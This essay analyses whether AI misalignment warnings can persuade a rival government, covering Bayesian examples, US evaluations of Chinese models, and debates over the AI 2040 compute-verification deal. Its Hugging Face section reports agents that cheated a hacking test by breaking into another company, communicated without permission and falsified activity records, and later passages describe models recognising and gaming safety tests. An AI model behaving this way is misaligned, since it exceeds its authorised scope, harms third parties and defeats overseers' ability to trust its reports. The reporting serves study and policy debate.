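Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and the listener can't check it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that cheap talk can still be informative, and that it can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer. A pilot who tells a co-pilot that an engine is failing hardly needs proof, since both want to land safely, but a racing driver who tells a competitor that the competitor's engine is failing does need it, since the driver gains if the competitor stops.

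A costly signal is a statement or act that people believe because faking it would be too expensive. A developer loses customers when it withdraws its best model, so it is unlikely to do so unless something is wrong.

Bayes' rule, which gives the change in a probability given new evidence, can show how much this matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese leaders think there is a 20% chance that one of their models is misaligned. They expect Washington to raise the alarm 90% of the time if the model is misaligned and 60% of the time if it isn't, since Washington would like them to slow down either way.

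Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be misaligned. Washington would accuse 180 of those and 480 of the 800 aligned ones, so the chance that an accused model is misaligned is 180 / (180 + 480), or about 27%.

Now suppose that experts from both countries test the model together. Their tests detect 90% of misaligned models and wrongly fail 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 of them misaligned, 180 misaligned models and 40 sound ones would fail. If the model fails, the chance that it is misaligned therefore rises to 180 / (180 + 40), or about 82%.

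Finally, suppose the Chinese developer itself would confess 50% of the time if its model were misaligned and 2% of the time if it weren't. A confession would raise the chance that the model is misaligned to 100 / (100 + 16), or about 86%.

| Source of the warning | Chance of a warning if the model is misaligned | Chance of a warning if it is sound | Belief after a warning | Belief if there is no warning |
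|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival government | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Joint tests | 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |
| The model's developer | 50% | 2% | 86% | 11% |

The developer's confession is the strongest warning, even though the developer would stay quiet half the time, because it is 25 times likelier when the model is misaligned than when it isn't. The ratio is 18 for the joint tests and only 1.5 for the rival. The last column shows that a rival that takes most opportunities to accuse provides more information when it stays silent than when it accuses.

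The strength of a confession as evidence depends heavily on the assumption that a company would falsely confess only 2% of the time. A company might gain from saying that its model is dangerous, perhaps because the claim makes the model look powerful or encourages rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. If it would falsely confess 20% of the time, a confession would raise belief that the model is misaligned only to 38%.

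Initial beliefs matter too. A government that initially sees a 5% chance that the model is misaligned would raise its estimate to about 49% if the model failed a joint test, but only to 7% if a rival made the accusation. Repeating the accusation wouldn't raise the estimate much further, because it would come from the same source with the same motive. If a government would accuse its rival whether or not the model was misaligned, its accusation shouldn't change anyone's estimate.

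### What the US government has found in Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests Chinese models and publishes the results, which so far have mostly concerned capability and security.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises a September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions designed to derail them. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

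These are security findings, since they concern what outsiders can make a model do. CAISI also made a political finding, that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. A model that repeats the Party's line may be doing what its developers intended, in which case it isn't misaligned in the sense used here. The key findings in NIST's summary don't include any evidence of a DeepSeek model pursuing goals of its own.

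The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that American AI "dominates". A Chinese listener who hears this has reason to raise the example's 60% figure, because his wording suggests that Washington would find fault with a Chinese model regardless. The label also reached readers in Hong Kong through the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*, which said that the report itself described Chinese models as "adversary AI".

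Chinese experts could check some of this work. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone with enough compute can rerun the public tests, though not the private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies. Washington also doesn't have to ask for the weights, which removes the obstacle the diplomats meet in *AI 2027*. But Chinese companies could start keeping their best models private, and China can't examine the weights of closed American models.

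CAISI's later evaluations focused largely on how far Chinese models trailed American ones. CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but still behind the leading American models. The following year, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 was roughly eight months behind the American lead, while DeepSeek had described V4 as about equal to much newer American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap where CAISI shows a widening one. If American officials and a Chinese developer can't agree on how well a model answers maths and coding questions, they are unlikely to agree on whether it is misaligned.

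CAISI has also published results favourable to Chinese companies. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with public weights when it came out in June. It judged the model's hacking abilities similar to those of an American model only four months older, and called its safeguards and security "mixed". In its preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, CAISI warned that its estimate of the model's hacking ability came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Because CAISI reports inconvenient results and admits when its evidence is limited, a sceptic in Beijing should give its findings some weight.

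Publicly, Chinese officials tend to respond to the motive behind American claims rather than the details. The clearest example is their response to the September 2026 accusation of distillation, which came from other agencies and wasn't about misalignment. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry's call for the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson also said she had not read the specific reports. Officials could issue such a denial whether or not they believed the accusation, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese engineers privately concluded.

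A commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a channel run by China's state broadcaster, comes closer to CAISI's subject. In the translation given in ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, the channel complains that Washington has defined cheaper and more open Chinese models as "safety threats" and asks for "a scientific definition that both sides can accept". This request could be a way to dismiss every American finding until the two countries agree on terms, which might take years, but joint tests would need such a definition.

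### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on computers that were supposed to be isolated. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

OpenBrain's safety team gets a hearing, but the warning inside OpenAI didn't reach the right people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant the communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or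 failed to act on.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were involved. In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in a "security incident". By late August, it was also calling the agents' behaviour misaligned and the episode a "warning shot".

Both descriptions are fair. The agents got through because security was weak, and they tried because they were pursuing a passing score in ways their developers never intended. This still falls far short of Agent-4's plan to build a successor that serves its own goals. A sceptic could accept every fact OpenAI published and still doubt that AI is likely to take over.

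OpenAI's admission hurt the company in some ways. It locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs and published what Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes as a 37-page technical post-mortem. But OpenAI had little choice about admitting something, since the victim had already gone public. The victim's disclosure makes the basic facts more believable, but it also makes the case a poor guide to whether a company would confess to misbehaviour that no outsider had noticed.

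OpenAI also let outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI didn't pay them. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' activity and estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway.

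This is better evidence than a company's word alone, but OpenAI kept considerable control. It set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the cuts they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved. The agreed scope also left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern. A foreign government would badly want to know both.

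The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used by about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made errors, and the investigators couldn't rule out deliberate deception. The agents under investigation had also falsified entries in about 7% of the activity records examined, although the falsifications found were small experiments. *AI 2027* has China's older models vouch for DeepCent-2, and the investigators here, in the first large investigation of this kind, were already relying on a model that was under suspicion.

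A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI's terms as extremely restrictive and wanted neutral investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. METR has set out what a fuller inquiry would involve, including tracing the misbehaviour to particular training runs. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At the pace of AI development in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain might have replaced the model before the investigators finished.

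Chinese media readily accepted that an American company had lost control of its AI. ChinaTalk reports that the science ministry's newspaper published a neutral, technical account that drew heavily on the American reports, which were available in Chinese. State-led social media channels promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control and about Hugging Face turning to a Chinese model for help. The state news agency, Xinhua, wrote that this model, GLM-5.2, had saved the day. Hugging Face had used it after commercially hosted models proved unhelpful, but ChinaTalk concludes that it mostly helped to work out, after the attack, what had happened.

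People could accept these facts without concluding that Chinese AI was dangerous too. Some in China did draw a wider lesson. The co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360 argued that the main point wasn't that Chinese models had beaten American ones, and called for strict limits on what any AI agent can access. But the patriotic interpretation was popular. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) observed that Washington and Beijing had spent the week arguing about whose models the world should use, when the most important news was what a model had done. The incident was hard to fit into that argument because, as Sherman (2026) pointed out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, an American model had attacked an American company and a Chinese model had offered a defence.

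### A shelved model

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had dropped the plan. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

This claim does concern misalignment, and OpenAI gave up sales and let competitors catch up by acting on it. No victim had forced OpenAI to make the claim, either. It is therefore closer to the developer's confession in the worked example than the Hugging Face admission was. But outsiders can't see the tests, and OpenAI could have had other reasons for the delay. It was under heavy scrutiny after the summer's incidents, and a company in that position might sensibly shelve a sound model as a precaution. That possibility makes the delay weaker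 evidence that this model was misaligned.

A rival government also can't infer from a cancelled release that development has stopped. Agent-4 does its damage inside OpenBrain, before the company releases it. Chinese officials who read about GPT-6.1 Astra could believe the report and still assume that OpenAI was using the model to build the next one.

### When a government is sincere and wrong

A government can show that it believes a claim by taking risks to back it, but it may still be mistaken. Before invading Iraq in March 2003, the US government claimed that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and informants' accounts to the UN Security Council. The US staked its reputation on the claim and went to war, but investigators who searched Iraq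 afterwards found no stockpiles.

In 2005, President George W. Bush's Silberman–Robb commission concluded that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but it had no mandate to examine how politicians had used them. It partly blamed unreliable sources and analysts who were too attached to the assumption that Iraq was hiding something.

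Officials could easily repeat that last mistake with AI. If they assume that a model is deceptive, they see a clean test result as further deception. The American diplomats in *AI 2027* reason this way when they suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged its tests. They happen to be right, but to the Chinese the accusation looks like one that no evidence could disprove. Washington would be more convincing if it said in advance which result would make it withdraw the claim.

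The Iraq case also supports independent checks. UN inspectors had been working in the country since November 2002 and had found no stockpiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Both were closer to the truth than the American agencies, but their findings didn't prevent the invasion, because the people who decided on it had other reasons for war and didn't trust the inspectors to find what Iraq was hiding.

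The episode still damages American credibility. At the Security Council, Powell held up a small vial to illustrate the danger of anthrax, and Chinese Foreign Ministry spokespeople have since mocked it as washing powder. They would probably bring up the vial again if an American official accused a Chinese model of misalignment.

### Could tests or accidents persuade a rival?

A pessimist would expect the evidence to stay ambiguous, leaving each government to believe whatever suits it. Tests may become less reliable as models improve, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports research finding that Chinese models went from almost never recognising safety tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote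 in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional.

If this reduced the share of misaligned models that the joint tests catch from 90% to 40%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, a failed test would still raise the estimated probability that a model is misaligned from 20% to about 67%. But a pass would lower it only to about 14%, instead of 3%. A pass would therefore be much weaker evidence that the model is aligned, though a government that wanted to carry on could still cite it to critics.

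More hopefully, Chinese leaders might believe a finding without having to take Washington's word for it. American researchers could publish a test, and Chinese researchers could run it on Chinese models without handing over the weights. Both sides could first try it on models they had planted a fault in, to measure how often it missed the fault or raised a false alarm. If Chinese researchers then found the fault in a Chinese model, their leaders would hear about it from their own people, as the General Secretary does. This would have to happen early, while humans still ran the tests and the models couldn't interfere with them, and in *AI 2027* it is too late by June 2028.

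Accidents can also persuade people, because a victim can confirm the damage whatever anyone thinks of the company responsible. The Hugging Face incident turned an abstract worry into something the Chinese science ministry's newspaper could report as fact. But people can easily blame a foreign accident on foreigners. ChinaTalk cites Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, who argues that China will have to see AI safety as a domestic priority before it takes meaningful action. An accident involving a Chinese model would probably do more to persuade Beijing than several involving American models.

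Waiting for accidents is also a dangerous way to learn. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents at Hugging Face left over a million entries for investigators to study, but a more capable model with something to hide would have strong reason to leave less evidence.

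So far, Chinese readers have accepted an American company's account of its own failure much more readily than Chinese officials accept American claims about Chinese companies. The US government might therefore persuade the Chinese government more effectively by publishing what went wrong with American models than by announcing that a Chinese model is misaligned. The account would need enough detail for Chinese researchers to look for the same faults. But such detail could also help a competitor, and a government that expects to win the race may prefer to keep it secret.

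## Could the two governments make an agreement and keep it?

In *AI 2027*, China seeks arms control and the United States prefers to extend its lead. The same team, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. It starts from a similar world, but in 2029 Washington and Beijing agree to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and each government gains the means to destroy the other's compute. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

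The AI Futures Project calls this Plan A. It recommends the deal and predicts its effects, but doesn't predict that the deal will happen. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and did some writing for the new scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story assumes the United States has good judgement, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart the United States when that benefits them. The scenario therefore assumes that an American government would make a sensible offer, and tests whether China would accept it.

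*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four other ways the United States could respond. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* describes Plan B as sabotaging China. In Plan D the race continues, and Plan S completely stops work on making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project says Plans B, C and D share the fault of leaving less time for safety. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, it argues that these plans would give developers a few months at most to try out alignment methods before they had to hand over to their AIs.

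### What the deal requires

The two governments first declare where their compute is. They tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. They then move nearly all existing chips into licensed datacentres that the other side's auditors can enter.

For a while, no one is allowed to train new models. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the governments would probably enforce this by allowing chips to run existing models but not to train new ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under what the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency. Companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but they keep the weights private because a hidden project could use published weights and terrorists could remove the safeguards.

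In this scenario, both governments raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate in the early 2030s. In the middle of the decade, they stop raising it at roughly the level of the best human experts. AIs at that level work on alignment inside heavily guarded datacentres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them. By 2040, the governments are confident enough in the results to give aligned AIs the final say over nuclear weapons, although people still run day-to-day policy.

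To enforce the deal, China builds its new datacentres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival can easily attack them. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces will move to seize the Chinese datacentres, and China will destroy the datacentres before they can be captured. The same applies to the American ones in Mongolia. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It wants a breakdown to return both countries to roughly where they were before the deal, without the compute they have built since.

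### Why either side would sign

Alexander gives two reasons for China to accept an agreement. Its leaders share some American worries about rapid change and loss of control, and they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position. The AI Futures Project's response to Krier relies mostly on the second reason and predicts that Chinese leaders will "wake up" to it as American AI improves. The plans and speeches those leaders had published by 2026 gave this prediction little support.

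In the story, the American government signs because a series of alarming incidents convinces it that it can't control events while the race lasts. Kokotajlo adds another motive in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A president can't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, but superintelligence would help in power struggles at home as well as abroad, and it might also turn on its makers. Americans who care little about China's fate could therefore want a deal to protect themselves.

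Both countries would have to give up a lot. Tom Davidson, who commented on a draft of the scenario, gives the figures in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The US share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. That cuts the American advantage from ten to one to less than two to one, and public research removes most of the advantage in methods. American AI companies lose much of their profit, and the AI Futures Project expects the leading ones to oppose the deal strongly. China has to open its datacentres to foreign auditors and publish research that the Party would rather control.

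Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that there may be no terms that suit both governments. Beijing would be attracted by access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better monitoring wouldn't help, because the dispute is about who gains from the deal.

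An example with invented numbers shows when he would be right. Suppose a safe future is worth 10, to be divided between the two countries, and a catastrophe is worth nothing to either. If they race and avoid catastrophe, the winner takes all 10. Both governments put the risk that a race ends in catastrophe at 30%, and America's chance of winning if it doesn't at 80%. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 to the United States and 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.4 to China. Because a race could leave both with nothing, any deal that gives the United States between 5.6 and 8.6, and China the rest, makes both better off than racing.

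If both governments are optimistic, there may be no deal that both would accept. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 95% chance of winning, China puts its own chance at 40%, and both see only a 10% risk of catastrophe. The United States would want at least 8.55 and China at least 3.6, which adds up to more than the 10 available. Unless they changed their estimates of winning, they could agree only if both put the risk of catastrophe at about 26% or more.

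So Friedman's objection is strong if the governments see little danger, but weaker if they are frightened. The example also assumes that the division stays fixed after the governments sign. In Plan A, China's share of compute more than doubles, and a stronger China could demand better terms. American officials would anticipate this when deciding whether to sign.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1946. Under the American Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled atomic energy, and the United States would have given up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet government wanted the bombs banned first and wanted to keep its veto over punishments for cheating. Either order would have left one country exposed, and the talks failed. The two countries didn't sign a treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963.

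Kokotajlo prefers a comparison with the American-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. The two governments had been hostile and still didn't trust each other, and Soviet spies were inside the American atomic bomb project. Yet American and Soviet officials were in constant contact and planned the war together. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together on AI in the same way, rather than signing a treaty and then working separately.

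The Allies showed that governments can cooperate without much trust. But they had a common enemy whose armies anyone could see, whereas officials may still be arguing about whether a misaligned AI exists. The alliance also broke down soon after the enemy surrendered. A successful pause could similarly weaken cooperation, because people who saw no disaster might conclude that there was never a danger.

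Kokotajlo also now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which wouldn't require Beijing's agreement at the start. He argues that Chinese developers build heavily on American progress, so slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too. If he's right, the United States would lose less by holding back alone than it would in the two-state game, where one side's restraint doesn't slow the other. Otherwise, it would give up some of its lead before getting anything in return.

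### Finding the hidden chips

Alexander describes the deal as "trustless", meaning that it should benefit each side even if the other cheats as much as it can. Friedman thinks the term is too strong. The governments would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

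Most of the chips would be easy to find because they sit in datacentres that use as much electricity as whole power stations produce. Inspectors could trace many of the rest through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project estimates inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate from the project's supplement on covert projects. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States also carries out its side well. The project is 80% confident that China could then hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips.

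In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research. The median hidden project would have 0.75% of the total, so open research would have about 67 times as much compute. In one branch of the story, a smaller Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and open research has about 200 times as much.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave China a decisive strategic advantage. The pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would have arrived, but that estimate is based on a leading company's compute. A hidden project would have a small fraction of that compute, so it could run far fewer experiments and far fewer AI researchers.

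The estimate depends on keeping the best algorithms out of the hidden project's reach, which is hard when everyone publishes. The AI Futures Project proposes holding back algorithmic progress and making AI more capable mainly by adding compute, because spies can copy algorithms but not datacentres. The same commenter asked what would stop a hidden team from rediscovering the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to use. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily tell what a hidden team has discovered.

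A much more efficient algorithm would be an even bigger problem for an agreement. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably find one that could make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict the spread of research instead of making it public. But another commenter pointed out that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's secret research, both governments would still learn of the algorithm, and either could then run it without the other's knowledge.

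The monitoring technology isn't ready. Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to prepare, and has recommended grants to organisations developing it. Kokotajlo puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and says monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new datacentre. Friedman is more pessimistic, citing the project's own assessment that many essential systems don't exist and that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Both views could be right, since a well-funded programme might take two years once it started, but nobody has started one yet.

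The actual figure could be higher than 1.4%, because the estimate assumes competent American enforcement, and American export controls long had a gap that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad. The AI Futures Project reports that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

### When one side cheats

Adding compute protects the deal against small hidden projects, but it makes a breakdown more dangerous because an intelligence explosion would happen faster. In Davidson's scenario, the world has about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. He cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (about 25 times faster)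 and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

Banned algorithms add to the danger. Companies can study and publish methods that the governments then forbid them to use, so a government that broke the deal could adopt all of them at once.

The safeguard against this is destroying the cheating government's datacentres, and Davidson has three doubts about it. The other government might not notice the violation in time, particularly if the cheater had millions of expert-level AIs looking for holes in the monitoring. It might not be able to destroy the datacentres quickly enough, since the cheater could send troops to defend them or copy its new model elsewhere before they were destroyed. It might also decide not to attack.

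The last of these worries him most. Under nuclear deterrence, neither country attacks, because the other would retaliate. If the same logic applied here, China would leave American datacentres alone after an American violation, because the US would destroy China's in return. Plan A depends on China being willing to attack them anyway. To stop the cheater from rebuilding, the other side would also have to destroy its chip factories and robots, which by then make up much of the economy.

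China would have a further reason to hesitate. The plan lets countries keep some compute in storage that the rival can't destroy, divided in the same proportions as before the deal, so mutual destruction would return China to a ten-to-one disadvantage. The government that had kept its word would have wrecked its own economy and fallen further behind, while the cheater might already have copied its most advanced model somewhere safe.

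Having little time makes the choice harder. Kennedy had six days between learning of the missiles in Cuba and announcing the blockade. A government facing an intelligence explosion in 2040 might have a few hours. Davidson suggests that very reliable AIs could carry out the strike without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but AIs responding to a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone had checked the alarm.

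False alarms are a serious problem even with humans in charge. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that an intelligence explosion, unlike a missile launch, might have no clearer sign than a disputed judgement by a panel of experts. A government could also trigger the destruction of both countries' compute for other reasons. Beijing might gain from it if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's. Friedman adds that in a crisis, exposed datacentres might tempt governments to seize or destroy them first.

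Davidson still sympathises with Plan A, but proposes changing it so that governments limit compute and let algorithms improve slowly. Less compute would then be available to fuel rapid AI progress, and governments could add more later if needed, which would be much easier than destroying datacentres they had already built. The drawback is that algorithmic improvements leak to hidden projects and may produce AIs whose reasoning humans can't read. The AI Futures Project takes the alternative seriously and accepts that limits on compute might be easier to enforce.

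### Who decides what is allowed

The governments would have to agree on which AI research to allow, as well as on where the chips are. In *AI 2040*, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, make threats and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

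*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that international agreements usually exist to replace this kind of contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has procedures for settling disputes that don't simply favour the stronger country. The plan has no such procedures, so the paper asks whether the intention is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It doesn't treat the gap as an oversight, because any tie-breaking rule that suited one government would tend to be unacceptable to the other.

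One *AI 2040* author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author thought even a loosely organised deal would be better than the race. That may be true of the outcome, but it doesn't address the critic's point about getting anyone to sign. Officials would have to accept a definite new danger, that a rival could cripple their economy, in exchange for relief from a danger many of them still consider speculative.

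The plan would also require each country to govern in ways it finds difficult. Friedman argues that it gives the United States Chinese-style command over industry and China American-style openness. American companies own the datacentres, Congress controls spending, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but independent audits and honest disclosure of military work would conflict with Party control. Séb Krier, who once worked on AI for the British government, raises a similar point about China, asking whether the AI Futures Project knows how the Chinese state works.

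The AI Futures Project replies to Krier's worry about state power by noting that an American president can already use the Defense Production Act and export controls against AI companies. This is a fair answer for the United States, although a government can have these powers and still fail to use them well for ten years. But it doesn't explain why the Chinese Communist Party would let foreigners and its own citizens see what its regulators were doing.

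Monitoring also depends on trust between citizens and their governments. Under the plan, governments could inspect most of what passes through AI systems. *AI 2040* guarantees that companies won't store users' conversations, but only on chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s worldwide. It allows up to 100 billion H100-equivalents, a million times as many, with no such guarantee. The author replies that Plan A would still work with far more private use, and that governments could abuse their access at least as easily under Plans B, C and D. Even if both points are true, a government could join the deal and then drop the privacy rules, and the other government would have little reason to enforce them.

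### How likely the deal is, and how long it might last

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect governments to follow its advice. Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance, while Rodriguez and Cox give 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it". The looser description may explain the higher range. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

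Friedman also cites the project's estimate that the deal would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6.3% a year, and the deal would have roughly even odds of surviving intact from 2029 to 2040. A constant rate is a simplification, because a new president or a crisis over Taiwan could raise the risk suddenly. A late collapse would also be worse than an early one, because the stock of compute would have grown.

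Past agreements suggest that a deal might not last. Alexander notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but that Russia's war in Ukraine disrupted the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. Inspectors could check whether Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew after the deal had been in operation for only about two years, because a new American president opposed it.

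The AI Futures Project argues that this fragility favors Plan A over Plan S. If a deal will eventually fail, governments should use the time before then to make AI safer, and more capable AIs could help. Plan S, a total halt, might end after a decade with the alignment problem still unsolved. But the project considers Plan S a serious proposal that might be better. It says governments should prefer Plan S if they expect the deal to be stable, or if they think more capable AIs would be more dangerous than helpful.

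In November 2025, a group of researchers published a draft international agreement that is closer to Plan S. They want to prevent the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely. They concede that the agreement would sacrifice a technological lead, could leak sensitive information through verification, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They still think it is worth pursuing because they consider a race more dangerous.

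Plan A would reduce some of these drawbacks and worsen others. Companies could keep selling more capable AI, so investors would have less to fear than from a halt. Publishing AI research would also leave inspectors with fewer commercial secrets to leak, though they might still learn about military uses. But Plan A would give up more of the American lead than the draft would, because Chinese companies would get the published methods as well as time to catch up.

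### Starting with something smaller

Friedman thinks cooperation is possible. He would start with hotlines, limited inspections of declared civilian datacentres, and shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities, with some relief from export controls in return. Each country could reverse its concessions, and the obligations would grow only if the early ones worked. This plan wouldn't expose either economy to destruction, but it might be too slow, because a hotline wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion that began two years later.

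Verification research is worth funding under either approach. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that investment now could lower the costs and security risks of checking an agreement, and so change what is politically possible later. This partly answers the complaint that monitoring can't create political will. Better tools for inspectors could change the mind of a government that wants a deal but fears cheating, though they wouldn't sway one that wants to win.

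A member of the *AI 2040* team wrote in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* that the plan "probably won't happen" because it depends on the American government deciding to change course. He expects more support once AI has disrupted more of the world, but hidden projects would be much more dangerous if an agreement came late in an intelligence explosion. Governments may therefore become willing to sign only when the deal is harder to enforce.

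The two governments took a small step in September 2026. Axios reported that after Trump met Xi, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Washington said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. The American title is little guide to the dialogue's subject, because Trump's administration uses the term so loosely.

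The announcement counts against the assumption that Washington and Beijing can't discuss AI. But the diplomats in *AI 2027* talk too, so a dialogue that sets no limits on compute or training is compatible with that scenario. An offer by either government to declare a datacentre, admit an inspector or delay a model would be a better test, because that government would be giving up secrecy or time.

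## Can a scenario help cause the race it describes?

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described how a rumour can ruin a healthy bank. Depositors hear that the bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it can't pay them all at once. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true.

Some critics think stories about an AI race could work the same way. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, assessed the risks of race talk as well as the risks of an actual race. An anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) warns that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself. Applied to a scenario, the argument has four steps:

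1. The scenario says that the rival is racing to AGI, or soon will be.
2. Officials believe it.
3. They speed up their own country's AI development, or try to slow the rival's.
4. The rival responds by racing.

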